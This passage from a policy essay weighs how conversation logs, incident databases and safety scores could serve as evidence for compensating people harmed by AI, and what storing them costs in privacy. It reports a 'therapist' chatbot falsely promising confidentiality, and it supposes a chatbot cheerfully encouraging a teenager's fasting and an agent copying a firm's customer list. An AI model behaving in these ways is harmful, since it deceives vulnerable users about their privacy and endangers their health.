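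Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for most customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this helps catch misuse, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. A legislature could require a longer retention period to protect victims.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators of an agent's failure need, including the prompts, the outside information the agent received, its written reasoning, its timestamped actions and the exact version of the model. An expert could use the timestamped actions to match the agent's log to the firm's server records. The paper recommends that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and cites Anthropic's 30 days as an example. Developers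 would keep them longer for risky uses, such as agents with access to users' accounts, or if an investigation required it. That would work for incidents reported within weeks. For injuries discovered later, a legislature would need to match the storage period to the filing period, because someone with three years to sue could otherwise find that the logs had been deleted after 30 days.

### What incident databases record

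Public databases of AI incidents can't make up for missing logs. The AI Incident Database collects each "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). An entry therefore shows that somebody made an allegation. Both this database and the OECD's incident monitor draw on news articles. Ezell and colleagues note that neither holds activity logs, system details or information about an agent's tools.

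In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined 9,705 entries from three databases, 7,027 of them from the OECD's monitor, and used one article to represent each entry. They did not remove duplicates when an incident appeared in more than one database. They looked for compensation among other responses, but warn that a news report of a payment doesn't establish that anyone received it.

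Journalists' choices about what to cover also shape these databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that they miss unreported incidents and contain too many from large English-speaking companies. Of the four claimants, the firm would be the most likely to appear, and only after the developer's announcement. The fraud against the pensioner would be one of many similar crimes that few newspapers cover individually, and the illustrator's lost commissions don't count as an incident.

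*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a newer collection that requires details of how an agent failed and what controls it had, and marks a detail as missing when no public source supports it. These entries could help a legislature decide which events to put on an injury table, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

### Could logs do what dose records did?

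Officials could estimate cancer risk from a radiation badge reading by using studies of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors. Conversation logs are better proof of exposure than badges because they contain the exact words and the time of each message, so nobody has to reconstruct the exposure decades later from colleagues' results. But no study links a given transcript to a given rate of illness. The teenager's copy of the conversation proves what the chatbot wrote, but her probability of causation is still 23%.

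Linking accounts to health records could fill that gap, but only with very large numbers of people. Suppose one teenager in 1,000 needs hospital treatment for an eating disorder each year. To detect a 30% increase reliably, a study would need about 200,000 users and 200,000 non-users. It might need only hours of use and safety scores, not the text of users' conversations.

A safety score is the closest equivalent to a radiation badge reading, since software records it during the conversation and it reveals far less than the conversation itself. As with the badge, the party that may have caused the harm chooses the measuring tool. Some French badges in Polynesia couldn't register low doses, and safety software might similarly miss a chatbot that encourages fasting in a cheerful tone. Independent testers would need to run the software on conversations whose level of danger they already knew.

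### The cost to privacy

Text takes up little storage. If the teenager and the chatbot exchanged 10,000 words a day for eight months, the whole record would be about 14 megabytes, as much as a few photographs. The objection is that a transcript may reveal everything a child was ashamed to tell her parents, whereas a badge reveals only one number about a worker. According to Constantin, the chats that Character.AI put up for auction include users' conversations with "therapist" characters about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, along with IP addresses that can help identify the users. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that one such character told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

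If an agent copies a firm's customer list, the agent's log also contains the list, so keeping the log as evidence means keeping a second copy of the stolen data.

The New York Times is suing OpenAI, and for several months in 2025 a court order in the case made the company keep consumer chats that users had deleted. OpenAI called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary", but it complied by storing the chats separately and allowing only a small, audited team to reach them. The order ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI still holds some of the data. Keeping everyone's deleted chats is evidently feasible, but it meant storing conversations that millions of people thought were gone for the sake of one lawsuit. A compensation fund that required such storage would likewise affect all users, though only a tiny share would ever claim.

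Jones argues that deleting children's chats is not enough either, because a model can retain personal information from its training data. He wants the bankruptcy court to pause the sale of Character.AI's data and models, and cites cases in which US regulators made companies destroy models built on improperly collected data. Destroying the models would protect children's privacy, but experts could no longer test how the old model answers a girl who has stopped eating. Ezell and colleagues say that reconstructing an incident may require the same version of the model. If a court appointed a custodian for the chats, that person could also keep the models out of commercial use while letting experts test them.

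Developers could also help prove what was said in a conversation without storing its text. When a user downloads a chat, the company could keep only a short code calculated from the text, which would change if anyone altered a word. A fund could later check the claimant's copy against the code, which would prevent the company from disputing a genuine transcript and the claimant from inventing one. Nobody could read the chat from the code. This would not help a family that deletes everything in a panic, so the app should offer a copy before it closes an account.
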